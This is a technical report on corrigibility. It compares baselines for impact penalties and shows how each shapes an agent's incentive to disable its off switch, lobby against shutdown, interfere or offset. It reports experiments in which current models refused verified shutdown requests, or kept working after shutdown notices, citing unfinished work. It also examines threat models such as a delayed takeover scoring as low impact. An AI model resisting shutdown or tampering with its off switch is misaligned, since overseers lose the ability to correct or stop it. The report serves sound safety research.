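# How the Choice of Reference Policy Shapes Counterfactual Corrigibility Schemes

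## Corrigibility and the comparison with a reference policy

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting it or using manipulation to influence whether it happens. An agent here is a program that chooses actions to achieve a goal, and its principal is the person or group entitled to correct it or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the term to AI research in *Corrigibility* and asked whether anyone could design a capable agent with no incentive to resist correction. None of the designs they examined met all of their requirements.

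Many proposals compare the agent's behaviour with a reference policy, a rule of behaviour chosen by the designer, such as doing nothing, acting at random, carrying on undisturbed or imitating a person. The agent's incentives then depend on how its actual behaviour differs from the baseline, which is the state or value that following the reference policy would have produced. An agent penalised for every departure from "nothing happened" has different incentives from one penalised for every departure from "work went on as usual", even if both have the same task and the same off switch.

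### Why most goals favour avoiding shutdown

An agent can have a reason to resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. Suppose it maximises the expected value of a utility function U, a numerical score for outcomes. U is usually higher if the agent keeps running and keeps maximising U, so the agent has a reason to protect both itself and its goal. Soares and colleagues point out that this remains true even if the agent learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, because switching to the intended goal still rates poorly by the goal it has. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) treats shutdown and correction as nearly the same event, because shutdown is one kind of goal change, and a goal change amounts to shutting one agent down and starting another.

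Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, makes the argument precise. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, in which case it expects a press with probability g. It can also try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause the press, which raises it to h. These choices affect nothing else. Thornley assumes some innocuous-looking conditions, for instance that the agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what other options it has. If an agent meets these conditions and has a preference about whether the button is pressed, it will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. So an agent that meets the conditions and reliably leaves the button alone must have no preference either way. Further theorems suggest that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference, and that patient agents will accept losses now to influence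 the button later.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines how many goals make an agent prefer to stay on by counting reward functions, which assign a number to each situation the agent can be in. Shutdown is a dead end because the agent stays in one state for good. If the reward of every state is drawn at random between 0 and 1, an agent in the dead end receives 1/2 per step on average. An agent that can settle in the better of two states receives 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws. The general proof uses symmetry. If the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, then swapping the rewards of matching states turns each reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. Most reward functions therefore favour keeping options open. The theorem applies to optimal behaviour in environments with the right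 symmetries, and the paper leaves the extension to trained systems for later work.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) attempt part of that extension in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider all the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training and ask what those goals favour in a new situation where shutdown is one option. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep returning to produces a goal that does not. With n such states to swap, a share n/(n+1) of the goals favours avoiding shutdown, which is nine in ten when there are nine states.

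In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that agents will not necessarily pursue something just because it would help with most goals. Money would help with most of Thorstad's own goals, yet Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because robbery conflicts with other values Thorstad holds. Thorstad also rejects the counting argument's assumption that every goal that fits the training data is equally likely, arguing that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one merely because no albino snake appeared in training. This is a good objection to reading n/(n+1) as a forecast, but it does not refute the more modest point that motivates the schemes in this field, that a designer who has not checked an agent's goal cannot assume the agent is neutral about shutdown.

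Current models usually stop when told to. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions and gave seven current models a way to check the sender's signature. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on a benchmark of software repairs, 3.6% on a benchmark of terminal tasks and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. The open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any single model, 11.7% on terminal tasks. Some models confirmed the signature and still carried on, citing unfinished work. Without the signature check, refusals by Anthropic's Fable 5 on terminal tasks rose from 0% to 23.0%. A model that is willing to stop can also be stopped by the wrong party. Gemini 3.1 Pro halted on 26 of 32 fake requests that the researchers had planted in files and query results. These tests measure whether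 a model stops on request, and are weaker evidence of whether it would tamper with a switch in advance, the behaviour that most worries theorists.

### The desiderata of 2015

Soares and colleagues describe corrigibility first in informal terms. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. They then narrow the subject to a shutdown button and state five desiderata for the agent's utility function:

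1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the press.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they too obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises its normal utility function, the programmers' first and possibly flawed attempt at stating their goals.

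In the fourth desideratum, a subagent is a separate agent that the original agent builds. Thornley's narrower version of the problem requires an agent that shuts down when the button is pressed, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley calls an agent shutdownable if it shuts down when people want it to. Corrigibility requires more, including that the agent repair the button and that its successors be obedient.

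A small simulation in Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) shows that the second and third desiderata are in tension. An agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. It earns 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a "stop petrol cars" button, and −2 for each one afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, the public presses the button at the end of step six. The agent can make ten cars in a step, or make nine and use the remaining effort to lobby for an earlier or later press. It obeys the button once pressed, as the first desideratum requires, but lobbies for delay whenever lobbying has any effect. Raising the reward for electric cars after the press weakens that incentive. At exactly 2 the lobbying stops, and at 2.5 the agent lobbies for an earlier press. A fixed reward for shutdown must therefore be set to a single value, which the designer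 has to know before the agent starts.

Soares and colleagues also found tension between the fourth and fifth desiderata, because an agent that maximises its normal utility "otherwise" has no reason to put resources into making its machines obey the button. Nayebi goes further with an impossibility result in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a workshop paper of January 2026. The result concerns environments that contain an off action that yields zero reward from then on, an action that rewires the agent's reward to a high constant, and catastrophic states that the reward function mistakenly scores as positive. No single reward function whose discounted sum the agent maximises can satisfy all five desiderata across that class. Nayebi proposes splitting the reward into five parts and giving the safety parts strict priority over the task.

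### A narrower version of the problem

The desiderata apply to every shutdown, whether or not the agent was about to do harm. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restricts them to circumstances in which the agent's acts would lead to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. In those circumstances, the agent should shut down on request and should not try to prevent the request. Otherwise, it should pursue its goals competently. Thorstad also allows any kind of request, not just a button press, and drops the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent on course for catastrophe may do well to invite its own shutdown.

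The narrowing means that anyone who says the problem is hard needs stronger evidence. Refusing to stop in the middle of a harmless task no longer counts for much. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which three leading models kept solving maths problems after a shutdown notice between 88% and 95% of the time. Other researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply with the shutdown. Thorstad also argues that an agent should treat an urgent demand to stop as evidence that continuing would be disastrous, and that an agent that cares about human wishes has a further reason to comply.

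That reply works only for agents whose goals already include some concern for people, or whose beliefs respond to warnings in the right way. Comparison with a reference policy appeals to designers because it might work without either. But the narrower problem shows that a scheme which suppresses every attempt to stay running also suppresses the useful ones. Thorstad calls the resulting loss of performance a safety tax.

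### Measuring distance from a baseline

The schemes share a vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical feedback. A state s is a complete description of the situation at one time. An action a is what the agent does in that state, and it leads to a next state, which may depend on chance. A policy π is a rule that assigns to each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. A reward R(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 may make later rewards count for less. Most of these models include a null action ∅, which means "do nothing". *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step.

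The attainable value of a state is the most reward of a given kind that the agent could still collect from there:

V(s) = max over π of the expected sum R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards received from state s onwards under policy π. Attainable value measures what the agent could do, whatever it goes on to do. A locked door lowers the attainable value of every goal that lies behind it, even for an agent that never meant to go through.

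A penalty scheme then scores an action by its task reward minus a charge for distance from the baseline:

score = R(s, a) − λ · d(s′, b)

Here s′ is the state that the action leads to, b is the baseline, d is a non-negative measure of distance, and λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily distance counts. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, find that this form covers most proposals for limiting an agent's impact, and they treat the choices of baseline, distance and scale as separate design decisions. Krakovna and colleagues argue against the simpler option of prohibiting all irreversible actions, because an agent under that rule could not break eggs to make an omelette. With a penalty, a large enough task reward can outweigh the broken eggs, but saving a few seconds cannot outweigh a broken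 vase.

Distance can be measured in many ways, such as by the number of objects moved or the number of states that have become unreachable. For off switches, the most important measure is the change in attainable value, |V(s′) − V(b)|. The absolute value means that the agent is penalized for becoming more able to reach its goals as well as less able. This matters because, as *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) points out, if doing nothing would lead to shutdown, then escaping shutdown raises attainable value, and a penalty on decreases alone would not apply to the escape.

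Soares and colleagues were sceptical of penalties in general. They had in mind penalties for listed misdeeds, such as deceiving the programmers or blocking the button, and they expected a capable agent to look for misdeeds missing from the list. They compared this approach to fixing a bread-burning toaster by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. Penalising distance from a baseline avoids part of this objection because it needs no list and applies to any large change in attainable value, however the agent causes it. But the agent's task still rewards avoiding shutdown, and the penalty only outweighs that reward. If the agent finds a way to keep running while the measured distance stays small, it again has the full incentive to avoid shutdown.

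### Four jobs for a reference policy

The reference policy in the formula above sets the zero point of a penalty. Behaviour that matches the policy incurs no penalty, and the agent never has to carry the policy out. Nayebi's scheme makes this explicit by including doing nothing in the penalty as a hypothetical course of events but leaving it out of the agent's available actions. The designer assumes that correction remains possible under the reference policy. If the off switch would fail when the agent did nothing, the penalty gives the agent no reason to keep the switch working.

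A reference policy can also define an imagined world in which the scheme computes the agent's utility. Under utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues examined in 2015, if someone presses the button, the agent receives compensation for the utility it could have expected without the press. It therefore chooses its earlier actions as though the press will never come. Hudson's scheme scores each action as though the agent would refuse any correction, then adds a small bonus for accepting. In both cases the reference is a future without interference, and the agent's choices are fitted to that future even though nobody intends it to happen.

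Some schemes use the reference policy as a fallback, which the system carries out when one of its parts vetoes a decision, so the policy has to be safe to carry out. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an automatic driver on a motorway, which will probably crash if it does nothing. Doing nothing could therefore be a tolerable baseline for measuring change but a disastrous fallback. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use one cautious action for both purposes. They penalize deviation from it with weight λ and raise λ after bad outcomes, until the system defaults to that action.

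Finally, the reference policy can be a probability distribution over actions that the agent should stay near, taken perhaps from a person's habits or an earlier model's outputs. The agent incurs a penalty when its own probabilities differ from the reference. Because this penalty does not depend directly on consequences, it is high for an unusual action even if the action is harmless, and low for a common one even when it does damage. The designer must already have a source of behaviour worth staying close to.

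### A running example

The following example is original to this report and can be solved by hand. An agent acts in two steps. In the first step, it can work for a reward of 2, or it can disable its shutdown button or do nothing, each for a reward of 0. If the button is intact, the principal then presses it with probability one half, which shuts the agent down. If the agent is still running in the second step, it receives a reward of 10. There is no discounting.

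Working gives 2 now and an even chance of 10 later, for an expected total of 7. Doing nothing gives 5. Disabling the button gives up the 2 but makes the 10 certain, so an agent without a penalty disables it.

We now add a penalty on the change in attainable future reward relative to doing nothing in the first step. Future reward excludes the reward from the first step. The attainable future reward is 5 after doing nothing and also 5 after working, because working does not affect the button. After disabling the button, it is 10, a change of 5.

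| First action | Reward now | Attainable future reward | Total | Penalty | Total after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Disable the button | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5λ | 10 − 5λ |
| Do nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The agent works instead of disabling the button when 7 > 10 − 5λ, that is, when λ exceeds 0.6. This threshold depends on the stakes. If work gives a reward of w, the second step gives a reward of X, and the principal presses the button with probability p, the threshold is 1 − w/(pX). Raising the second step's reward from 10 to 100 raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.96. The threshold stays below 1 as long as the reward for work is positive, so in this example a designer who sets λ to 1 does not need to know the stakes.

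The result depends on leaving the immediate reward out of the penalty. Suppose instead that the agent were penalized λ for each unit by which an action's total reward exceeded the 5 available from doing nothing. The penalty would be 2λ for working and 5λ for disabling the button. For λ below 1 the agent would still disable the button, for λ above 1 it would do nothing, and at exactly 1 all three actions would tie, so no value of λ would make working the single best choice. The penalty must separate reward earned by doing the task from reward gained by staying switched on, and it can do so here because the two arrive at different steps.

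The example tests only the second desideratum, on preventing the press. It stipulates that the agent shuts down when the principal presses the button, and it gives the agent no way to cause the press or build a successor. The solution also relies on the null action leaving the button intact and the chance of a press the same as if the agent worked. With another reference action, the same three choices can carry different penalties. If the principal were instead certain to press the button on an idle machine, the attainable future reward after doing nothing would be 0. Working would then carry a penalty of 5λ and disabling the button a penalty of 10λ, so for λ above 1.4 the agent would do nothing and be shut down.

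## Comparing the world with its starting state or with an agent that never acted

The two simplest baselines both date from the moment the agent begins to run. Write s₀ for the state of the world at that moment and bₜ for the baseline t steps later. The starting-state baseline stays where it is:

bₜ = s₀

The initial inaction baseline moves. It is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had taken the null action ∅ at every step since it began. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, write it as

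bₜ = T∅ᵗ(s₀)

where T∅ is one step of the world under the null action and the superscript means t such steps in a row. If chance plays a part, bₜ is a probability distribution over states. In a world where only the agent changes anything, the two baselines are identical. They differ once clocks tick or people walk about.

Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about how the world came to suit people. For the starting-state baseline, the assumption is that the initial state is already well arranged. For initial inaction, it is that the processes under way at the start are leading somewhere acceptable.

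### The vase on the conveyor belt

In their 2018 paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues illustrate both baselines with a conveyor belt. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break after five steps, and the agent runs for twenty steps. Let the distance d be 1 when the vase is intact in one state and broken in the other, and 0 otherwise.

The starting state contains an intact vase. If the agent ignores the belt while doing an unrelated task, the vase breaks at step five and the agent incurs a penalty of λ at each of the fifteen remaining steps. If it lifts the vase off the belt, it incurs no penalty, so it gains 15λ by interfering. Saving a vase does no harm, but the agent has the same incentive to take away a plate of sushi that the belt is carrying to a hungry customer.

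Under initial inaction the vase breaks in the baseline too, so an agent that ignores the belt incurs no penalty and has no incentive to interfere. Suppose the designer wants the vase saved and gives the agent a single reward of 50 for taking it off the belt. The agent does so and collects the 50, but from step five onwards the vase is broken in the baseline and intact in the world, so the agent is penalized λ per step. It can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting. A smaller λ does not remove this incentive, because the agent keeps the 50 either way and any positive penalty makes breaking the vase the better choice.

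Offsetting can also disable an off switch. Suppose a switch would have failed without the agent, and the principal gives the agent a one-off reward for repairing it. After collecting the reward, the agent gains by breaking the switch again, because a working switch departs from the baseline. Naiff and Goel add that offsetting becomes more dangerous with time, since people may have made decisions that rely on a change the agent made long ago.

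*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines interference. An interference incentive exists if some policy scores higher than the baseline policy when the task reward is set to zero, leaving only the extra reward or penalty meant to prevent side effects. The paper's scheme rewards the agent for each future task it could still complete, discounted by a factor γ for each step the task would take. Without a baseline, this scheme encourages interference even in a world of two states, where doing nothing moves the world permanently from the first state to the second and one other action keeps it in the first. If F₀ and F₁ are the probabilities that a future task requires the first state or the second, staying in the first state scores higher than doing nothing whenever F₀ > (1 − γ)F₁. At γ = 0.99, this condition holds unless the second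 task is at least a hundred times as likely as the first.

An initial inaction baseline removes the incentive by comparing the agent with a hypothetical reference agent that has done nothing since the start. If the real agent would need n steps to complete the future task and the reference agent would need n′, the reward is γ^max(n, n′). The maximum is never smaller than n′, so no policy can get more than γ^n′, which is the reward for doing nothing.

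The proof covers only deterministic worlds. If there is a 10% chance that a person will walk in and knock over a vase, the agent should leave the person alone when that happens and leave the vase alone when it doesn't. A baseline that averages the two cases describes neither. Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing outcomes under the same random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events, but they do not know how to do this outside a simulator.

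### The relative reachability experiments

The 2018 paper tested the baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square. Krakovna and colleagues combined each baseline with three ways of measuring distance:

- Unreachability is 1 − R(s′; b), where R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x. With discounting, R is γ^N if the quickest route takes N steps. Without discounting, it is 1 if a route exists and 0 if none does.
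- Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline.
- The third measure is the average change in attainable value over a set of reward functions.

Some versions of the second and third measures counted only losses, while others also counted gains. The researchers also included stepwise inaction, a baseline that replaces only the agent's latest action with doing nothing.

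A simple learning agent trained for 10,000 episodes on each combination, with 20 random seeds. In the sushi test, it received a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square and could get there equally fast with or without taking the dish. In the vase test, it received a reward of 50 for lifting the vase off the belt. In the third test, a box blocked the agent's way, and the shortest route pushed the box permanently into a corner. In the last test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal.

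| Unwanted behaviour | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the sushi | With relative reachability and attainable value | Never | Never |
| Puts the vase back | Never | With five of eight penalties, and sometimes with a sixth | Never |
| Pushes the box into the corner | With unreachability | With unreachability | With unreachability |
| Disables the off switch | Never | With the three penalties on relative reachability or attainable value that count only losses | No result |

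Some of the passes mean little. Unreachability passes the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because nothing the agent does can restore the starting state, so the penalty is always at its maximum and has no influence on the agent. Two undiscounted penalties pass the vase test with the initial-inaction baseline because they do not penalise the rescue, so the agent has no penalty to offset. Lifting the vase makes no state unreachable, since the agent can always put it back.

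For each penalty, the researchers also tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. A designer in a new environment would not have that score to choose a weight by. The failures are therefore stronger evidence than the passes, since a penalty that failed did so even at the best of the eight weights.

Turner and colleagues found the same division in a separate set of gridworlds. They used attainable utility preservation (AUP), a penalty on changes in attainable value, with 30 randomly generated reward functions. With the starting-state baseline, the agent stopped a pallet on its way to a person. With the initial-inaction baseline, it passed four of the five tests. It failed the vase test because it rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt.

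The 2020 scheme did well on the sushi test once it had an initial inaction baseline. The baseline reduced interference from once per episode to zero in the exact version of the agent, and from an average of 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode in a version that estimated the values with a neural network.

### The starting state and the off switch

The starting-state baseline looks much worse in the two-step button example than in the off-switch test. Working in the first step earns 2. If the button is intact, the principal then has an even chance of pressing it before a second step worth 10. At the start the agent can still disable the button, so its attainable value is 10. Working or doing nothing lowers that value to 5, while disabling the button keeps it at 10.

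| First action | Total before penalty | Attainable future reward | Change from the start | Total after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 − 5λ |
| Disable the button | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 − 5λ |

No value of λ makes working the best choice in this example. If work earns w, the second step earns X and the principal presses the button with probability p, disabling the button beats working by pX(1 + λ) − w under the starting-state baseline and by pX(1 − λ) − w under the null-action baseline. A heavier penalty therefore strengthens the incentive to disable the button under the starting-state baseline and weakens it under the null-action baseline. The starting-state penalty can also create that incentive. If work earned 6, an agent without a penalty would prefer working, by 11 to 10, but an agent with the starting-state penalty and λ above 0.2 would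 disable the button.

Alexander Turner described this effect in a comment on Victoria Krakovna's forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020). Turner was discussing a baseline that uses the current state, which is also the starting state at the agent's first step. An agent that is running and could avoid shutdown has a high attainable value, so allowing the shutdown counts as a large change. Turner expected this baseline to create "pretty heavy shutdown avoidance incentives".

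Experiments conflict on whether an agent with a starting-state baseline disables its off switch. In the 2018 tests, the agent left the switch alone under every starting-state penalty, which Krakovna and colleagues say is probably because disabling it is irreversible. In Turner and colleagues' version, the agent disabled the switch unless λ exceeded 1. They attribute this to attainable values that already allow for disabling the switch at the next step, so that doing it changes little. In their set-up, a λ above 1 also makes the penalty for finishing the task larger than the reward, so the agent probably gains nothing by staying on.

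The conflict may come partly from the weights, since Turner and colleagues used 0.67 and the 2018 paper used whichever weight performed best. The distance measure also matters, because a switch that nobody can restore is itself a lost option, and a measure that covers many states will count that loss. The button example has only one source of reward, and the button only threatens it. The starting-state baseline can protect a switch when losing the switch counts for more than the agent losing its own future, but a designer has no general reason to expect that.

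### A world where nobody switched the agent on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, take the agent out of the reference world altogether. Their baseline is the world in which the AI never started. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the start signal runs along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X the event that it does not. One of their measures of impact is

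R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Here V_w lists the values in world w of millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The hope is that no AI could take over the world without disturbing many of these quantities. The comparison works even if the AI is almost certain to start, because a conditional probability does not depend on how likely its condition is.

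The result depends on what people do when the signal fails. Armstrong and Levinstein concede in a footnote that people "will likely just try turning it on again". If the engineers succeed within an hour, the reference world contains a running AI from then on. Whatever the AI would do after that hour happens in both worlds and cancels out of R, so a takeover planned for the following week could count as low impact. People might also build a replacement AI. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the AI disregard later attempts to start it, but leave the details to other work. A designer who follows that suggestion replaces the world that would really have followed with a more convenient one.

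"Never switched on" can also be defined in two ways. Conditioning on the signal having failed changes the probability of anything that failure is evidence for. If power cuts were the usual cause of failure, the reference world would be one with a power cut. A counterfactual would remove the signal and keep everything else as it was. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this alternative but use conditional probability for simplicity.

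Neither reading is the same as inaction because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. An idle robot, for example, can still block a corridor. Armstrong and Levinstein would reduce the difference by sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside can see whether it is active. This precaution is awkward for corrigibility, because a principal who cannot tell whether the agent is running will find it hard to judge when to stop it.

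The never-on world is also a poor baseline for attainable value. An agent that never started can attain nothing, so the baseline in the button example would be 0, the same as when the principal was certain to press the button on an idle machine. Here too, if λ is large enough, an agent that can shut itself down without penalty will do so instead of working.

### Keeping initial inaction by changing the task reward

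Krakovna keeps the initial inaction baseline and allows offsetting, because some offsetting is useful. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again before the wind knocks something over. Whether offsetting is desirable depends on whether the effect is part of the task. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, whereas an unbroken vase is the purpose of the rescue. The penalty cannot distinguish the two cases, so Krakovna relies on the task reward to do so, which should be given in every state where the task remains done.

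In the vase example, the agent would earn 1 at each step while the vase is intact, instead of 50 for the rescue. Keeping the vase then yields 1 − λ per step and breaking it yields 0, so the agent keeps it for any λ below 1. On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna attributed the offsetting in the vase test partly to its one-time reward. In an early version of the test, the agent repeatedly moved the vase off and back onto the belt to collect the reward again.

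The bound of 1 holds because the rescue changes only one thing. If it led to m differences from the baseline, each with a distance of 1, the reward per step would have to exceed λm. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, raised the case of an AI that finds a cure for cancer. The patients live longer and do things they otherwise would not have done, all of which differs from a world in which the AI did nothing. The reward has to outweigh all those differences, or the agent gains by undoing some of them. Krakovna agreed that such downstream effects are hard to specify and to separate from side effects, and thought that doing so might require information about human preferences. Designers turned to impact penalties largely to avoid supplying that information.

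Lindner and colleagues raise three further objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harmful side effects of the rewarded states. Many tasks don't clearly end. And an agent that continues to earn reward after finishing its task has a reason to prevent shutdown. In the vase example, an agent with fifteen steps left would lose 15(1 − λ) if switched off, whereas one that had already received its single reward of 50 would have no task reward left to lose. A designer could avoid this loss by continuing to reward the agent for the intact vase after shutdown, but in the usual models shutdown ends the reward.

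Initial inaction also has the technical drawback that the agent must know how long it has been running to compute the baseline. The post offers two ways to avoid this. One is to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing (the inaction rollout), draw a single state from that prediction at random, and use it as the baseline throughout. On the conveyor belt, this could bring both problems back, because a state from before step five contains an intact vase and rewards interference, while a later one contains a broken vase and rewards offsetting. The other way is to calculate one penalty at the outset by comparing a rollout of the agent's whole policy with the inaction rollout. This requires a model of everything the agent might do, whereas the inaction rollout requires only a model of what happens when it does nothing.

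Where the designer cannot write a reward that covers the task's effects, Krakovna suggests restarting the baseline each time the agent receives a task reward, provided that such rewards are rare. The new baseline starts from the rewarded state and runs forward with the agent doing nothing. Once the agent has received its reward of 50, the baseline contains a vase beside the belt, so putting the vase back on the belt would incur a penalty. Restarting also keeps the baseline from drifting. Krakovna pointed out on AXRP that the longer an agent runs, the less the world without it resembles the present one, though she called the restarts "kind of ad hoc". After a restart, however, the penalty no longer covers anything the agent did before the reward. If the agent disables its off switch and then completes a task, the new baseline contains a disabled switch, and repairing it incurs a penalty.

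## Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment

The stepwise inaction baseline starts afresh at every step instead of dating from the moment the agent began to run. It is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action only:

bₜ = T∅(sₜ₋₁)

Here sₜ₋₁ is the state in which the agent chose that action, and T∅ is one step of the world under the null action. sₜ₋₁ already includes the effects of everything the agent did earlier and everything people did in response. Turner and colleagues, who introduced this baseline, chose it partly because it includes those effects. The baseline depends on the assumption that people keep adjusting the world to suit themselves as the agent acts.

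### The AUP formula

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) combines this baseline with attainable value. Besides the task reward R, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which stand for other things someone might want from the agent. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of kind i that the agent could collect by taking action a in state s and then pursuing Rᵢ as well as possible. The agent maximises R_AUP:

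Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The penalty is the sum of the changes, in either direction, that the action makes to each attainable value compared with doing nothing. Suppose two auxiliary goals have attainable values of 6 and 4 after doing nothing. If the agent smashes a vase that the second goal requires, the values become 6 and 0. The penalty is 4 and the scale is 10, so the agent loses 0.4λ. If it moves a chair and the values become 6.2 and 3.9, it loses only 0.03λ.

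Dividing the penalty by the scale makes the units irrelevant, so multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten changes nothing. Adding a constant to every auxiliary reward still matters, because it raises the scale without changing the penalty. Turner and colleagues therefore also let the designer divide by the penalty of some mild action, which removes that dependence too. They loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be. The correct reward need not be among the auxiliary ones, because they expect that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

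### Why the agent gains nothing by interfering or offsetting

The penalty compares each action's attainable values with those of the null action, so the null action never incurs a penalty. Every other action incurs a penalty of zero or more. The formal test for interference sets the task reward to zero. An agent that always does nothing then scores 0, and no policy can score higher, so the agent has no incentive to interfere. Unlike the proof for initial inaction, this argument also holds in partly random worlds, because Qᵢ already averages over chance events.

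For the same reason, the agent has no incentive to offset. After it lifts the vase off the conveyor belt and collects its single reward of 50, no task reward remains, so doing nothing is again at least as good as any other action. Lifting the vase incurs at most one penalty. The next baseline has the vase beside the belt, so putting it back would be a new change and could incur a second penalty.

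### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

The simplest form of the stepwise baseline misses delayed harm. Suppose an agent at the top of a tower lets go of a vase, which breaks three steps later, and the distance between two states is 1 if the vase is broken in only one of them. Just after the agent lets go, the vase is in the air, while in the baseline the agent is still holding it. The vase is whole in both, so there is no penalty. From then on, the baseline also starts with the vase falling, so the vase breaks in the baseline too and the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

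Measuring attainable value helps only if the agent can no longer save the vase. Attainable value is the value the agent would get if it pursued an auxiliary goal as well as possible from the next step. If the agent puts a vase on a moving belt and could still take it off, goals that need the vase lose little value, even if the agent is going to leave it there.

Inaction rollouts address this by comparing two predictions. According to a comment on the forum post *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*, one predicts the result of the agent's action followed by k null actions, and the other predicts the result of k + 1 null actions. In the falling vase example, if k is at least 3, the vase is broken in the first prediction and intact in the second. The agent therefore incurs the penalty when it lets go of the vase.

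Turner and colleagues compare the two predictions at a single future step, which misses anything that happens later. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted average over all future steps, called the rollout value:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · (V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …)

Here sₖ is the state after k null actions from s. If V is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it breaks, an action that breaks it n steps later lowers the rollout value by γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, a break three steps later lowers the value 97% as much as an immediate break, and a break a hundred steps later lowers it 37% as much.

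Rollouts assume that the agent stops acting after the action under evaluation. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent considering a jump therefore cannot plan its landing. The first move of any manoeuvre then incurs a penalty for the damage that would follow if the agent stopped halfway. They suggest predicting what the agent would actually do next, for instance by assuming that it follows its current policy.

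### The red light and the open door

Rollouts also fail when a task requires the agent to start something harmful and then stop it in time. In her forum post on baselines, Krakovna gives the example of an agent that drives along a straight road from A to B and receives a reward on arrival. Once it has accelerated, the car keeps its speed unless the agent brakes. Her example has six states:

- s₀: the car is parked at A.
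- s₁: the car is moving towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing.
- s₂: the car has run the light and hit the pedestrian.
- s₃: the car has reached B after the collision.
- s₄: the car has stopped at the light.
- s₅: the car is moving again and the pedestrian is safe.

Let G be the reward for reaching B. If the pedestrian's death counts as a distance of 1 and no other difference counts, the penalties with rollouts are as follows.

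| Move | If the agent does nothing after the move | If the agent does nothing instead | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, s₀ to s₁ | The car hits the pedestrian | The car stays parked | λ |
| Carry on, s₁ to s₂ to s₃ | The car hits the pedestrian | The same | 0 |
| Brake, s₁ to s₄ | The pedestrian lives | The car hits the pedestrian | λ |
| Accelerate again, s₄ to s₅ | The pedestrian lives | The pedestrian lives | 0 |

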